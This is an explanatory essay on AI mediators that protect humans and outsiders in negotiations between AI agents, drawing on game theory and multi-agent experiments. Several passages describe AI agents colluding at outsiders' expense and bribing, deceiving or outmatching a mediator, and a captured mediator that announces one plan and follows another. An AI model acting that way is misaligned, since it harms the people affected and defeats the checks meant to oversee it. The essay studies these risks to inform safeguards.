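# Mediator agents that represent humans in bargaining between AI systems, and how they can be bribed, deceived or outmatched

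## What a human-representing mediator is supposed to do

A human-representing mediator is an AI system that joins a negotiation between other AI systems to protect human interests. The idea belongs to research on multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents with different goals act in the same setting, and it borrows terms from game theory and human mediation. Companies already use software for some of their bargaining. Madmon and Tennenholtz's *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* lists automated negotiation, financial trading and online marketplaces among the places where agents act for whoever deployed them. When both sides of a deal use such agents, the terms may become binding before any human has read them.

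Suppose a supermarket chain and a haulage firm each send an AI agent to negotiate a delivery contract. The agents find that the companies would save a total of £10,000 a month if the lorries drove through a residential street between two and five in the morning, and they agree to split the savings between the companies. Residents would put the cost of their broken sleep at £14,000 a month, but neither agent has any instructions about them. So the city adds a third agent to the negotiation to represent the residents.

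### Terms from economics and game theory

Economists call each company a principal and the system that bargains for it an agent. The principal-agent problem is that an agent may serve its principal badly, because it pursues something else or because it knows things that the principal cannot check. The agent need not intend to cheat. For example, if developers rewarded the haulage agent for closing deals, it might close a bad one. The two agents may also favour each other over both companies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when AI systems interact, describes collusion as secretive cooperation between some parties at the expense of others, and extends the term to AI agents that share a goal their designers did not want. In the delivery case, the companies could therefore need protection from their own agents, and the residents could need protection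 from the contract.

Game theory adds a way to predict what the players in a bargain will do. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, as it is in a social dilemma, where each player does better by holding back, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if all contributed. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a version in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only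 Nash equilibrium.

Madmon and Tennenholtz describe a similar trap in contract bargaining, which arises before the agents meet, when two principals choose which agent to send. Each can pay for a strong model or use a cheap one. Player 2 can also switch on a market-price tool, which makes the bargaining more efficient but gives Player 2 an advantage. A player's payoff is its share of the joint surplus minus the cost of its agent. The figures below follow from functions that Madmon and Tennenholtz chose for illustration. Each cell lists Player 1's payoff first.

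| | Player 1: strong | Player 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 2: strong** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Player 2: cheap** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Player 2: strong, with tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Player 2: cheap, with tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Whatever the other player chooses, Player 1 does better with the cheap model and Player 2 does best with the cheap model and the tool. The only equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where each player gets 3.90, although both would prefer the top left.

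To compare outcomes, Madmon and Tennenholtz mostly use social welfare, defined as the sum of the players' payoffs, which is 7.80 at the equilibrium and 8.14 in the top left cell. This common measure leaves out the people on the delivery street, who are not players. The night contract gains the companies a total of £10,000 a month, but it is a net loss of £4,000 a month when the residents are included.

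### Three jobs, and the power each one needs

The phrase "human-representing mediator" combines three separate jobs: coordinating the parties, representing one side, and using a veto to protect outsiders. An agent could be good at one of them and useless at the others.

A coordinator, like a human mediator, helps the parties find terms that both accept. *MedAIting with the Mediators*, by Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, defines mediation as conflict resolution in which a neutral third party supports the disputants. Based on interviews with 21 professionals, it identifies "leadership without authority" as one of the central difficulties of the job. An AI coordinator also needs the parties' information and their willingness to listen, and the weakest kind needs nothing more. Some coordinators have greater powers. In the kind of mediation that Tewolde and colleagues study, a player may delegate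 its decision to the mediator, which then acts for everyone who has delegated, following a plan that all the players know beforehand. When all of them choose to delegate, game theorists call this a mediated equilibrium.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also consider mediators that forbid options or charge for them. In their example, if the mediator bans the market-price tool, the game settles at 4.62 for Player 1 and 3.85 for Player 2. The total rises to 8.47, but Player 2 gets slightly less than the 3.90 it had before. This type of mediator aims to raise the total, so a party that wants its own share defended needs a different kind.

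A better coordinator may make things worse for the residents. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), an early research agenda for the field, warns that skill at cooperating can harm people outside the cooperating group, as when bidders in an auction collude over prices. It also hypothesizes that large and widely spread gains in cooperative skill do good on balance, because cooperators benefit by definition and harm to outsiders is only a second-order effect. But the gains are not widely spread when two companies have excellent agents and a street of people has none.

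A representative takes the residents' side and bargains for them. It has to know what they want, and it needs authority to accept or refuse terms in their name. Its designers choose how much authority to give it. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), a study of bargaining in groups of three, distinguishes an Advisor, which proposes moves that the human may reject; a Coach, which comments on moves that the human proposes; and a Delegate, which acts alone. If the companies' agents settle a contract in seconds, only something close to the Delegate can keep up.

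The representative also needs something to trade, which negotiating skill cannot supply. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay on AI agents that bargain over the side effects of other people's activities, Krier treats the starting entitlement as a constitutional choice in which a society decides whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet. If the residents of the delivery street hold a right to quiet, their agent asks for £14,000 a month, the companies will not pay more than the £10,000 they save, and the lorries run by day. If the companies instead have a right to drive at night, the residents must find at least £10,000 a month to buy them off. In theory the street is quiet either way, but the residents may not have the money, and Krier concedes that wealth affects what people can bid and therefore which outcome the market reaches.

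A guard checks the contract against some standard of harm to outsiders and blocks any contract that fails, rather than bargaining for a share. It must see the terms before they become binding, and the contract must have no force without its approval, or the agents can bypass it by striking the deal directly. A law could ensure this, as could a payment system that releases no money until the guard has signed. Someone other than the two companies must also appoint and pay for the guard, since a mediator that the parties can dismiss will probably not refuse them often. The companies have little reason to grant any of these powers, which makes the guard more like a regulator than an ordinary mediator.

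A veto can also do damage, as in Krier's example of a homeowner who names an absurd price to hold up a building project. He proposes a bargaining club in which each homeowner privately enters the lowest price they would accept. Software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same price. Krier says homeowners then do best by entering their true minimum, but this can be right only if no single entry moves the common price much. He would also charge people a periodic fee on the price they claim, and make any coalition that vetoes a project reimburse those who lose by the veto.

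An AI guard with no stake of its own would not hold out for money, but it could still refuse too many deals. If the night contract had saved the companies £20,000 a month, blocking it would have destroyed more value than it protected. It would have been better to let the lorries through and compensate the street's residents, and working out that compensation is a representative's job.

If one agent does all three jobs, the companies have good reason not to tell it how much the night route saves them, though they would tell a neutral coordinator. The agent could use the figure to raise the residents' price or to stop the contract.

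### Who has proposed such an agent

Few published proposals include an agent that represents humans in bargaining between AI systems, and none has become standard. Most related work covers one part of the idea.

The idea of a mediator comes from research on cooperation between AI agents. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* suggests that agents that cannot trust each other's promises could delegate decisions to a trusted third party, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* mentions mediation among the ways AI systems could help settle conflicts. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a more recent agenda for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tewolde asks which infrastructure supports mutually beneficial outcomes between AI agents. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies conflict between AI systems. In its *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni looks for changes to bargaining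 strategies that leave all parties better off, whatever strategies they began with.

Mutual benefit of this kind reaches people who take part in the bargain, directly or through a loyal agent, and the residents of the delivery street do neither. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023), a paper from within the field, also objects that work on cooperative agents often takes a trusted central mediator for granted. It cites the antitrust litigation over Google's advertising auction as a warning against relying on one.

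"AI mediator" also has a more traditional meaning, which is software that mediates between people. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares AI and human mediators in disputes between a buyer and a seller, and *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that prepares people for mediation through private conversations. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a hypothetical facilitator that interviews groups of 3 to 300 people and suggests next steps. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *What would success look like?* lists mediators that help humans find consensus as one of the notable proposals in its area. In these settings, people speak for themselves and can object to what the mediator suggests. Findings from them are not direct evidence about bargaining between AI agents, so applying them there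 requires a separate argument.

The idea of an AI that represents a human in bargaining comes mainly from a debate about gradual disempowerment, the worry that people lose influence bit by bit as AI systems take over the work that made them needed. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt proposes giving everyone a competitive and aligned AI representative that would both advise them and pursue their interests directly. One reply to his post raises the problem of entitlements again, asking what such an agent could do for a worker whom robots have outclassed and who has nothing left to bargain with.

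In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) thinks that personal representatives would help marginally. He argues that corporations and states would have representatives too, so people also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens. He briefly mentions the possibility of AIs aligned to humanity as a whole, but does not describe what one would do in a negotiation.

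Other writers would have AI agents represent people in politics. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that agents could take part in local government proceedings for people who lack the time to attend. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper about a platform where AI representatives deliberate for their users, warns that agents that misrepresent those users could distort the result without the affected people noticing.

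Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, comes closest to the delivery case. In his essay, every person has an advocate agent. A lorry's agent sees a price for entering a street where a child has asthma, and pays it or takes another route. The agents of 10,000 residents near a factory instantly form a coalition and name a collective price for more pollution. These agents bargain on behalf of people affected by someone else's plans, but each is loyal to its own user, and there is no human-representing mediator over them. Krier leaves the guard's job to the state, which enforces the contracts and forbids some actions at any price.

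A single agent that both mediates and protects outsiders would have to combine these parts, and the support for each is very different. The evidence on the coordinator comes from game theory and trials with AI agents. The case for universal representatives rests largely on essays and forum posts, and the case for an AI guard rests on analogy with law and regulation.

### Interference and the weaker mediator

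The two companies' agents would gain if the third agent let the night contract pass. They could bribe it with a hidden side payment, meaning anything of value that changes what it does, from money to a promise of future work. They could deceive it by reporting six lorries a night when they plan for thirty. Or they could predict which terms it will pass and draft a contract that meets its test but still does the harm. A reader commenting on Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute site warned that the owner of a more powerful agent could combine deception and bribery, first duping the payment system and then bribing whoever comes to enforce the rules.

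The mediator presumably becomes easier to deceive and predict as the companies' agents pull further ahead of it in skill. Nobody has promised the residents a model as good as the ones the companies can buy. Greenblatt's proposal assumes competitive representatives. Kulveit would expect a citizen's cheap representative to lose to a corporation's expensive one, but he says the matter is unclear and asks for a theory of how differences in cognitive power change the bargains that agents can reach. His group tried to study the question by having various AIs negotiate, but cut the work back to almost nothing for lack of funding. A weak mediator might still protect the residents if it held a power that more skilled agents couldn't get around, such as a legally enforceable veto. Without such a power, it might only make the residents appear to have consented to the contract.

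## The case from game theory: a trusted mediator makes cooperation stable

Game theorists studied mediators for decades before anyone thought of placing one between AI systems. Their main finding is that a third party can make cooperation stable without the power to force anyone, provided each player does best by cooperating. The theorems behind this finding assume that players maximise their own expected payoff, so it applies to AI agents only as far as they behave that way.

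### Mediators that only recommend

Suppose two lorries reach the same loading bay at the same time every morning. One belongs to a large haulage firm, whose AI agent (Player 1) controls it. The other belongs to the woman who drives it (Player 2). Each player can insist on going first or give way. If both insist, the bay jams and both get 0. If only one insists, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both give way, they share the bay and get 6 each.

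| | Player 2: give way | Player 2: insist |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: give way** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Player 1: insist** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this game chicken, and Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, uses these payoffs to show what an adviser can add. Without an adviser, the game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one player always insists and the other always gives way. In the third, each player independently gives way with probability 2/3, so both insist and the bay jams one morning in nine on average. Neither player can gain by changing, because against such an opponent giving way earns 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 4.67 on average and insisting earns 2/3 × 7 = 4.67.

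A mediator that can only talk now joins the game. Each morning it draws one of three outcomes with equal probability: both players give way, only Player 1 does, or only Player 2 does. It then tells each player whether to give way, but not what it told the other. If both obey, each player gets 6, 2 and 7 equally often, an average of 5.

The driver and the firm's agent each do better to obey the mediator if the other does. If the driver hears "insist", she knows that the mediator told the firm's agent to give way, because it never tells both to insist. Obeying gets her 7 and disobeying gets her 6. If she hears "give way", the firm's agent is equally likely to have heard either message. Obeying then gets her (6 + 2) / 2 = 4 on average, while insisting gets her (7 + 0) / 2 = 3.5. The same calculation applies to the firm's agent. The advice must be private, because if the driver learned that both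 had heard "give way", she would insist and get 7 instead of 6.

Aumann calls such a pattern of recommendations a correlated equilibrium. Let p(j, k) be the probability that the mediator recommends move j to Player 1 and move k to Player 2, and let h(j, k) be Player 1's payoff when they make those moves. Player 1 has no reason to disobey if, for every recommended move j and every alternative q,

Σₖ p(j, k) × [h(j, k) − h(q, k)] ≥ 0

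The sum runs over every move the mediator might have recommended to Player 2, and each bracket is what Player 1 would lose by switching from j to q. A matching inequality must hold for Player 2. In the loading-bay game, the sum for "give way" is 1/3 × (6 − 7) + 1/3 × (2 − 0) = 1/3, and the sum for "insist" is 1/3 × (7 − 6) = 1/3, so both conditions hold strictly.

That spare room means the mediator can do better. *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'* (Forges and Ray, 2024) gives a formula for the scheme with the highest total payoff in games of this kind. Here the scheme puts probability 1/2 on both players giving way and 1/4 on each of the other two outcomes, which earns each player 5.25. If the mediator recommended any more often that both give way, a player told to give way would gain by insisting. No mediator can therefore get the players to 6 each, although both would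 prefer it.

*On the Value of Correlation* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2008) measures the value of advice in a game by comparing the highest total payoff under a correlated equilibrium with the highest total under an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In the loading-bay game the totals are 10.5 and 9.33, a gain of 12.5%. The paper proves that the gain cannot exceed a third for two players with two moves each and no negative payoffs, but has no upper limit once a third player joins or one player has a third move. Even in the smallest games, there is also no limit on how far advice can fall short of what could be achieved by dictating every player's moves.

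The prisoner's dilemma shows why. In Aumann's version, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets nothing. The players would average 3 each if they let a coin toss decide which of them defects. But the player told to cooperate would gain by defecting, whatever the other was told, so following advice to cooperate is never in a player's interest.

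In experiments, people mostly behave as the theory predicts, though not reliably. Forges and Ray review studies in which a mediator advised players in chicken and similar games. In one, by Duffy and Feltovich, people followed about 75% of recommendations that came from a correlated equilibrium and 53% of those that did not.

### The same adviser, captured

Suppose the haulage firm bribes the mediator to tell the firm's agent to insist every morning and the driver to give way. The driver still believes the mediator is following the honest scheme, so she expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from insisting, and she obeys. She gets 2 instead of her old average of 5, and the firm gets 7.

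Finding out that the mediator has been captured would not help her much. Once she knows that the firm's agent will insist, she can give way and get 2, or insist and get 0. Giving way is still her best reply, because the captured mediator has picked the Nash equilibrium that suits the firm. For the same reason, the laboratory finding that people often ignore bad advice is not very reassuring. In those experiments, "bad" advice meant advice that a player would gain by disobeying, whereas she would lose by disobeying this advice.

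The driver cannot tell from a single recommendation that the mediator is dishonest, since the honest one also told her to give way on two mornings out of three. Ten such recommendations in a row would be suspicious, because the honest scheme produces that run with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.017. She could notice sooner by keeping a record of what the firm's lorry did. Under the honest scheme, she alone gives way on one morning in three, so the probability of ten such mornings in a row is about 1 in 59,000.

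A more careful mediator would cheat less. Suppose it still recommends the shared bay a third of the time, but tells the driver to give way alone on 40% of mornings and the firm on about 27%. Both players would still do best to obey. The firm's average would rise to 5.33 and the driver's would fall to 4.67, the same as she would expect in the random equilibrium without a mediator. She would be told to give way on 73% of mornings instead of 67%. It would take about 200 mornings for that excess to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for calling a difference real.

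Aumann's main theorem is that rational players who start from the same probabilities will play a correlated equilibrium, whether or not anyone advises them. After the bribe, the firm and the driver no longer share the same probabilities, because the firm knows the new scheme while the driver still believes in the old one. She needs a way to check how the mediator draws its recommendations, which the theory of correlated equilibrium does not provide.

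### Mediators that act for the players

A mediator that only gives advice is weak because players hear the advice before they decide whether to follow it. Forges and Ray describe a scheme, called a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which each player must accept or refuse the mediator's randomly drawn move before seeing it. In one of their games, with three moves for each player, the only equilibrium without a mediator gives each player 3. If both accept the mediator's draw in advance, each gets 4 on average, while a player who refuses when the other accepts gets at most 2.67. If the mediator only gave advice, players would gain by disobeying some of it. However, committing in advance adds nothing in games with only two moves per player, so it cannot make cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma.

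To make cooperation stable, a mediator must be able to respond when a player refuses to use it. *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2006) studies such mediators, to which players may delegate their moves.

*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) sets out the formal definition of a mediator, which has two parts. The first is a set of messages that each player may send to the mediator. A player that sends no message acts for itself. The second is a joint strategy for every possible group of players that do send one. Each strategy is a rule that turns the group's messages into a probability distribution over the moves the mediator will make for the group's members. Two players can form three such groups, and ten can form 1,023. In the simplest version the only message is "play for me", and Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that this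 version can support every mediated equilibrium that one that allows more messages can.

Ivanov and colleagues apply the idea to a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 7 and the other loses 5. The mediator gives each player a third move, which is to delegate. If both players delegate, the mediator cooperates for both, and if only one delegates, it defects for that player.

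| | Player 2: defect | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: defect** | 0, 0 | 7, −5 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: cooperate** | −5, 7 | 2, 2 | −5, 7 |
| **Player 1: delegate** | 0, 0 | 7, −5 | 2, 2 |

The top and bottom rows show that Player 1 gets the same from delegating as from defecting if Player 2 defects or cooperates, but gets 2 instead of 0 if Player 2 delegates. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and sometimes better, so a player can choose it without trusting the other. When both delegate, they reach the mutual cooperation that no adviser could have secured. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to defect gets 0 from either defecting or delegating, but neither player has a reason to prefer it.

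The same method improves on the adviser in the loading-bay game. If both players delegate, the mediator gives way for both and each gets 6. If one stays out, the mediator insists on behalf of the player who delegated, and the one who stayed out gets at most 2. So both delegate, and their total is 12, compared with 10.5 under the best possible advice.

Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that in every symmetric game, some mediated equilibrium reaches the highest possible total payoff. A game is symmetric if all players have the same moves and any two who swapped moves would also swap payoffs. Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, illustrate the method with an example that works as follows for ten lorry drivers and two roads. The slow road always delays a driver by 1.1 hours. The fast road causes no delay unless all ten drivers use it, and then each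 loses an hour. The fast road is better for each driver whatever the others do, so all ten take it and lose ten hours between them. Advice can't change this, because no driver would follow a recommendation to take the slow road.

A mediator that drives for them can solve this problem. If all ten delegate, it picks one lorry at random for the slow road and sends the other nine down the fast one, for an average loss of 0.11 hours each. If any lorry refuses, the mediator crowds the fast road by sending all the others down it. The lorry that refused then loses at least an hour whichever road it takes, so none refuses.

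The guarantee depends on symmetry, and it disappears when Davis and colleagues let the jobs differ in size. With two players and delays that grow in proportion to the load, the best mediated equilibrium can cost 21% more than the best possible outcome. With other patterns of delay, the mediator in some cases can do no better than the best Nash equilibrium. A person who bargains with companies' agents is almost always in an asymmetric game, because the two sides differ in what they want and in what they can do to each other. A mediator may still help that person, but the general theorem does not show that it will.

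### What the right to refuse protects

This kind of mediator looks safer than one with power to command, because players can refuse to delegate. Ivanov and colleagues call the arrangement fair, meaning that each player who delegates expects to get at least as much as it would by acting alone. How much that guarantee is worth depends on what a player would get by acting alone, which the mediator partly determines.

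If Player 1 captures the mediator in the same prisoner's dilemma, the mediator can announce a new plan. When both players delegate, it will usually cooperate for both, but with probability 2/7 it will defect for Player 1 and cooperate for Player 2. Player 1's average payoff rises from 2 to 3.43. Player 2's falls from 2 to 0, which is also what she would get by refusing to delegate, so delegating is still a best reply for her. The mediator has taken everything she gained from cooperation, but it cannot openly take more, because she would then refuse and defect.

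In the loading-bay game, the right to refuse protects the driver less. A captured mediator can announce that it will insist for the firm and give way for her, and that it will still insist for the firm if she refuses to delegate. She gets 2 if she delegates and at most 2 if she doesn't, so this too is a mediated equilibrium. Before there was a mediator, she averaged 4.67 in the random equilibrium. Refusing on her own doesn't restore that game, because the mediator still plays for the firm.

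Both examples assume that the captured mediator announces its real plan. If it could announce the honest plan but follow another, Player 2 in the prisoner's dilemma would still delegate and could lose 5 every time.

### Stability against groups

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing their move alone, but AI agents that negotiate can also coordinate with each other. Strong equilibrium is a stricter test, which requires that no group of players can all gain by changing their moves together. Tennenholtz notes in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* that strong equilibria rarely exist. For example, mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma fails the test because both players would gain by switching to cooperation together.

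Mediators make such stability more common. In a strong mediated equilibrium, every player delegates and no group can gain by withdrawing together. The prisoner's dilemma above has one when both players delegate, because no joint change would give both of them more than 2. Tennenholtz reports that every balanced symmetric game has a strong mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff. A game is balanced, roughly, if the players can share the total so that no group would do better on its own.

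Symmetric games in general have a weaker guarantee, which covers groups of up to k players whenever the number of players is a multiple of k! (k × (k − 1) × … × 1). With 12 players, the guarantee covers pairs and groups of three, because 12 is a multiple of 2 and of 6. It does not cover groups of four, which would require a multiple of 24, so a plan that is stable against groups of that size may or may not exist.

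Mediators that only recommend actions do worse on this test. The matching concept for them is strong correlated equilibrium, in which no group can gain by agreeing to deviate before it hears the advice. *All-stage strong correlated equilibrium* (2010) shows that such an equilibrium also withstands deviations that players plan later, when the recommendations arrive in stages. The fair scheme at the loading bay fails this test. If the driver and the firm's agent could make a binding deal to ignore the mediator and always share the bay, both would get 6 instead of 5. The captured scheme, in which the firm always insists, passes because no deal can give the firm more than 7. So stability against groups doesn't show that a mediator is treating people fairly.

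An acting mediator can deter a group of players from leaving only through the moves it makes for those who stay. Peleg and Procaccia show in *Mediators and Truthful Voting* that this sometimes fails. Suppose five people vote, and the option with the most first choices wins. Two of them want option a, while the other three each have a different favourite and all rank a last, so a wins with two votes. If those three leave the mediator and all vote for b, then b wins with three votes, however the mediator casts the two it still controls.

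A person who faces several companies' agents may be in the same position as those two voters. If the agents withdraw together and only the person still delegates, the mediator can punish them only by withholding what the person could have withheld, such as labour, money or a signature. If the agents need none of these, the mediator has nothing to threaten them with.

Better information helps the mediator to some extent. Peleg and Procaccia distinguish a simple mediator, which knows only who has refused, from an informed one, which also sees what the refusers chose and can respond accordingly. An informed mediator is plausible in a communication network, where every message passes through a router. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz study how a mediator's information affects what it can achieve, and find a natural class of mediators that can make fair and efficient outcomes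 stable against deviations by groups.

Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's *Group Dominant Strategies* describes the games to which this applies. All players must have the same available moves, and players who choose the same move must get the same payoff. Their choices may still affect the others differently, as when large and small jobs share a machine. In such games, an informed mediator can secure the outcome that is best for the worst-off player. Of these results, this is the closest to the purpose of a mediator that represents humans, because it protects the worst-off player instead of raising the total payoff. But the mediator must see everyone's moves before it makes its own.

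In the same paper, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz warn against generalising from the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, a mediator can guarantee that no player or group would do better by staying out, whatever everyone else did. They argue that this is in a sense the only game in which a mediator that can't see the other players' moves can offer this guarantee. In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, even a mediator that can see those moves cannot offer it in general.

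### Bargains with stages and secrets

Most negotiations take several steps, so the timing of the mediator's advice matters. Forges and Ray give an example from Myerson. Player 1 first decides whether to walk away, which gives both players 3, or to continue. If the game continues, the players must settle on one of two deals, which give them 7 and 2 or 2 and 7. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. A mediator promises to wait until Player 1 has decided to stay, then toss a fair coin and announce which deal they should make. Player 1 stays because the expected payoff is 4.5, compared with 3 for leaving. Player 2 also gets 4.5 on average.

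If the mediator gave all its advice at the start, Player 1 would walk away whenever the coin favoured Player 2. No scheme that gives all its advice at the start can give Player 2 a payoff above 3. The mediator creates value here by withholding advice until the right moment, and the scheme would fail if Player 1 could predict the toss.

So far, the mediator has known everyone's payoffs. In a real bargain, each side knows things that the other doesn't. Suppose each lorry carries fresh food that will spoil on some mornings, and only the person or agent in charge of the lorry knows which mornings. To let fresh food go first, the mediator would have to ask. If it always believed the answer, both sides would claim to carry fresh food every morning.

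Myerson and Forges developed communication equilibrium for such cases. Players report their private information to the mediator, which then recommends a move to each of them, chosen with probabilities that depend on all the reports. No player should be able to gain by lying, by disobeying, or by lying and then disobeying. A theorem simplifies the search for good schemes: if players can reach an outcome through any exchange of messages with a mediator, however elaborate, they can also reach it through a scheme in which they report honestly and obey.

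The mediator gets honest reports by giving up some outcomes it would choose if it knew the truth. At the loading bay, a driver who claims to carry fresh food might have to wait on another occasion, even if the claim is true. To work out what would tempt a driver to lie, the mediator's designers must also estimate how often each driver carries fresh food and how much each would lose from a delay.

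A mediator of this kind is harder to replace than an adviser, though Forges and Ray note that players can sometimes reach the same outcomes by exchanging messages directly. It is also more dangerous to capture, because it collects secrets from every side. In the model, it uses them only to choose its recommendations, but a captured mediator could pass the driver's reports to the firm.

### What the theorems take for granted

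These results depend on three assumptions. The first is that the mediator is reliable. Tennenholtz says that reliability is the only source of power for one type of mediator, which steers a game by promising payments that it may never have to make. Monderer and Tennenholtz likewise assume that their mediator is guaranteed to follow its plan. In the basic models, the mediator has no payoff of its own, so no one can bribe it. These assumptions are reasonable for studying what an honest mediator could achieve, but they cannot show that an AI system given the job would stay honest. A proof that allowed for bribery would have to treat the mediator as another player.

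The second assumption is that the players know the mediator's plan in advance. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz describe the plan as a conditional contract, which lists what the mediator will do for those who sign, depending on what everyone else does. Such a mediator is more like a set of published rules than a third party who judges each case. A language model that decides case by case has no such list, so the theorems apply to it only if the players can predict its choices well enough to know what would happen if they refused to sign.

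Experience alone can't fully reveal a mediator's plan either. When the mediator works as intended, everybody delegates, so the players never see it carry out its threats. In the example of the ten lorries, the mediator has a separate instruction for each of 1,023 groups but normally uses only one. It could have a perfect record and still fail to respond if the haulage firm's agent withdrew. To find that out, the players would have to inspect the plan itself or test the mediator on cases that have not yet come up. Such tests are more necessary when the mediator is trained by trial and error, as in the work of Ivanov and colleagues, because its plan is then a neural network and not a contract that anyone can read.

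The third assumption is that the people who need protection are players in the game, but the residents of the delivery street are not. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that when a mediator's decisions significantly affect outsiders, its designers can model them as players too. Including the residents would make their lost sleep count, but it would not give them a credible threat against the companies. If the model leaves them out, a perfectly reliable mediator with a published plan will help the two companies agree on the night contract.

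## The case from experiments: mediators among learning agents and language models

In four trials published between 2021 and 2026, AI agents mostly behaved as the theorems about mediators assume. Agents that did badly on their own usually did much better once an honest mediator could act for them.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

The two older trials used reinforcement learning, in which a program plays a game many times and gradually favours the moves that have earned it the most. Such agents choose almost at random at first, so they rarely all delegate at once. A mediator that threatens to punish anyone who stays out will therefore often have to carry out its threat. McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, point out that the punishment also hurts the players who delegated. For example, if one diner refused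 to let a booking platform choose a restaurant for them, a punishing platform would send everyone else to the restaurant that diner picked, and many of them would not get a table.

Their alternative, the Pareto Mediator, punishes nobody. Each player submits a move and states whether the mediator may change it. For the players who delegate, the mediator picks the moves that give them the highest total payoff without leaving any of them worse off than under the submitted moves. If fewer than two players delegate, it changes nothing.

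This works well at the loading bay from the last section. Suppose the driver and the haulage firm's agent both submit "insist" and delegate. These moves would give them 0 each, so the mediator gives way for both and each gets 6. Neither can gain by submitting anything else. But the firm's agent can refuse to delegate and insist every morning. The driver's best reply is then to give way, which leaves her with 2, as it would without a mediator.

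McAleer and colleagues prove that in a two-player game, delegating a move is never worse than making the same move alone. With more players, staying out is sometimes better, and the mediator does not protect those who stay out. Suppose two equally good restaurants have one table each. A woman books the first, while two men both book the second, so each man has an even chance of getting a table. If the men delegate, the mediator can move one of them to the first restaurant. He still has an even chance and the other man is now sure of a table, but the woman, who was sure of hers, now has only an even chance. In their restaurant simulation, McAleer and colleagues avoid this by offering only vacant tables, but their general rule does not include that restriction. The residents of the delivery street are in the woman's position, since they have not delegated.

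In simulations of randomly generated games, the punishing mediator matched the Pareto Mediator when there were two players with two moves each, but fell behind as the number of players or moves grew. The restaurant simulation, built from Yelp reviews, tested an honest mediator that only partly knew what the diners wanted. When its estimates were wrong, agents stopped delegating, which left them better off than if a central planner with the same estimates had chosen for them.

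Ivanov and colleagues trained the mediator alongside the players. They trained their first version, which they call naive, only to maximise the total reward of the agents that joined it. This was enough in the prisoner's dilemma, where both agents learned to join about 96% of the time.

The naive mediator failed in a public goods game with three agents. Each agent has one unit, which it can keep or contribute. The game doubles all contributions and divides the result equally among the three. If everyone contributes, each agent gains 1. If only two contribute, each of them gains 1/3, while the agent that kept its unit gains 4/3. A naive mediator contributes whenever two agents have joined, because a gain of 1/3 each is better than nothing. The third agent therefore does better by staying out.

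To prevent this, Ivanov and colleagues added two constraints to the mediator's training:

- An agent that joins must expect at least as much as it would get by staying out.
- An agent that stays out must not expect more than it would get by joining.

Each constraint has a weight that grows during training for as long as the mediator breaks that constraint. The first weight makes a member's own reward count for more in the mediator's goal, and the second makes an outsider's reward count negatively.

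In the three-agent game, the second constraint determines what the mediator should do when only two agents have joined. If it contributes for them with probability p, the third agent expects to gain p × 4/3 by staying out and 1 by joining, so the two options are equal when p is 0.75. A higher probability would give the third agent a reason to stay out, while a lower one would reduce the two members' expected gain of p × 1/3 each more than necessary. The trained mediator learned a probability of 0.774.

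The constraints mattered more as the number of agents grew. The table gives the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Number of agents | No mediator | Naive mediator | Constrained mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 0.0 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

With 25 agents, the average rate of joining was 12% for the naive mediator and 93% for the constrained one.

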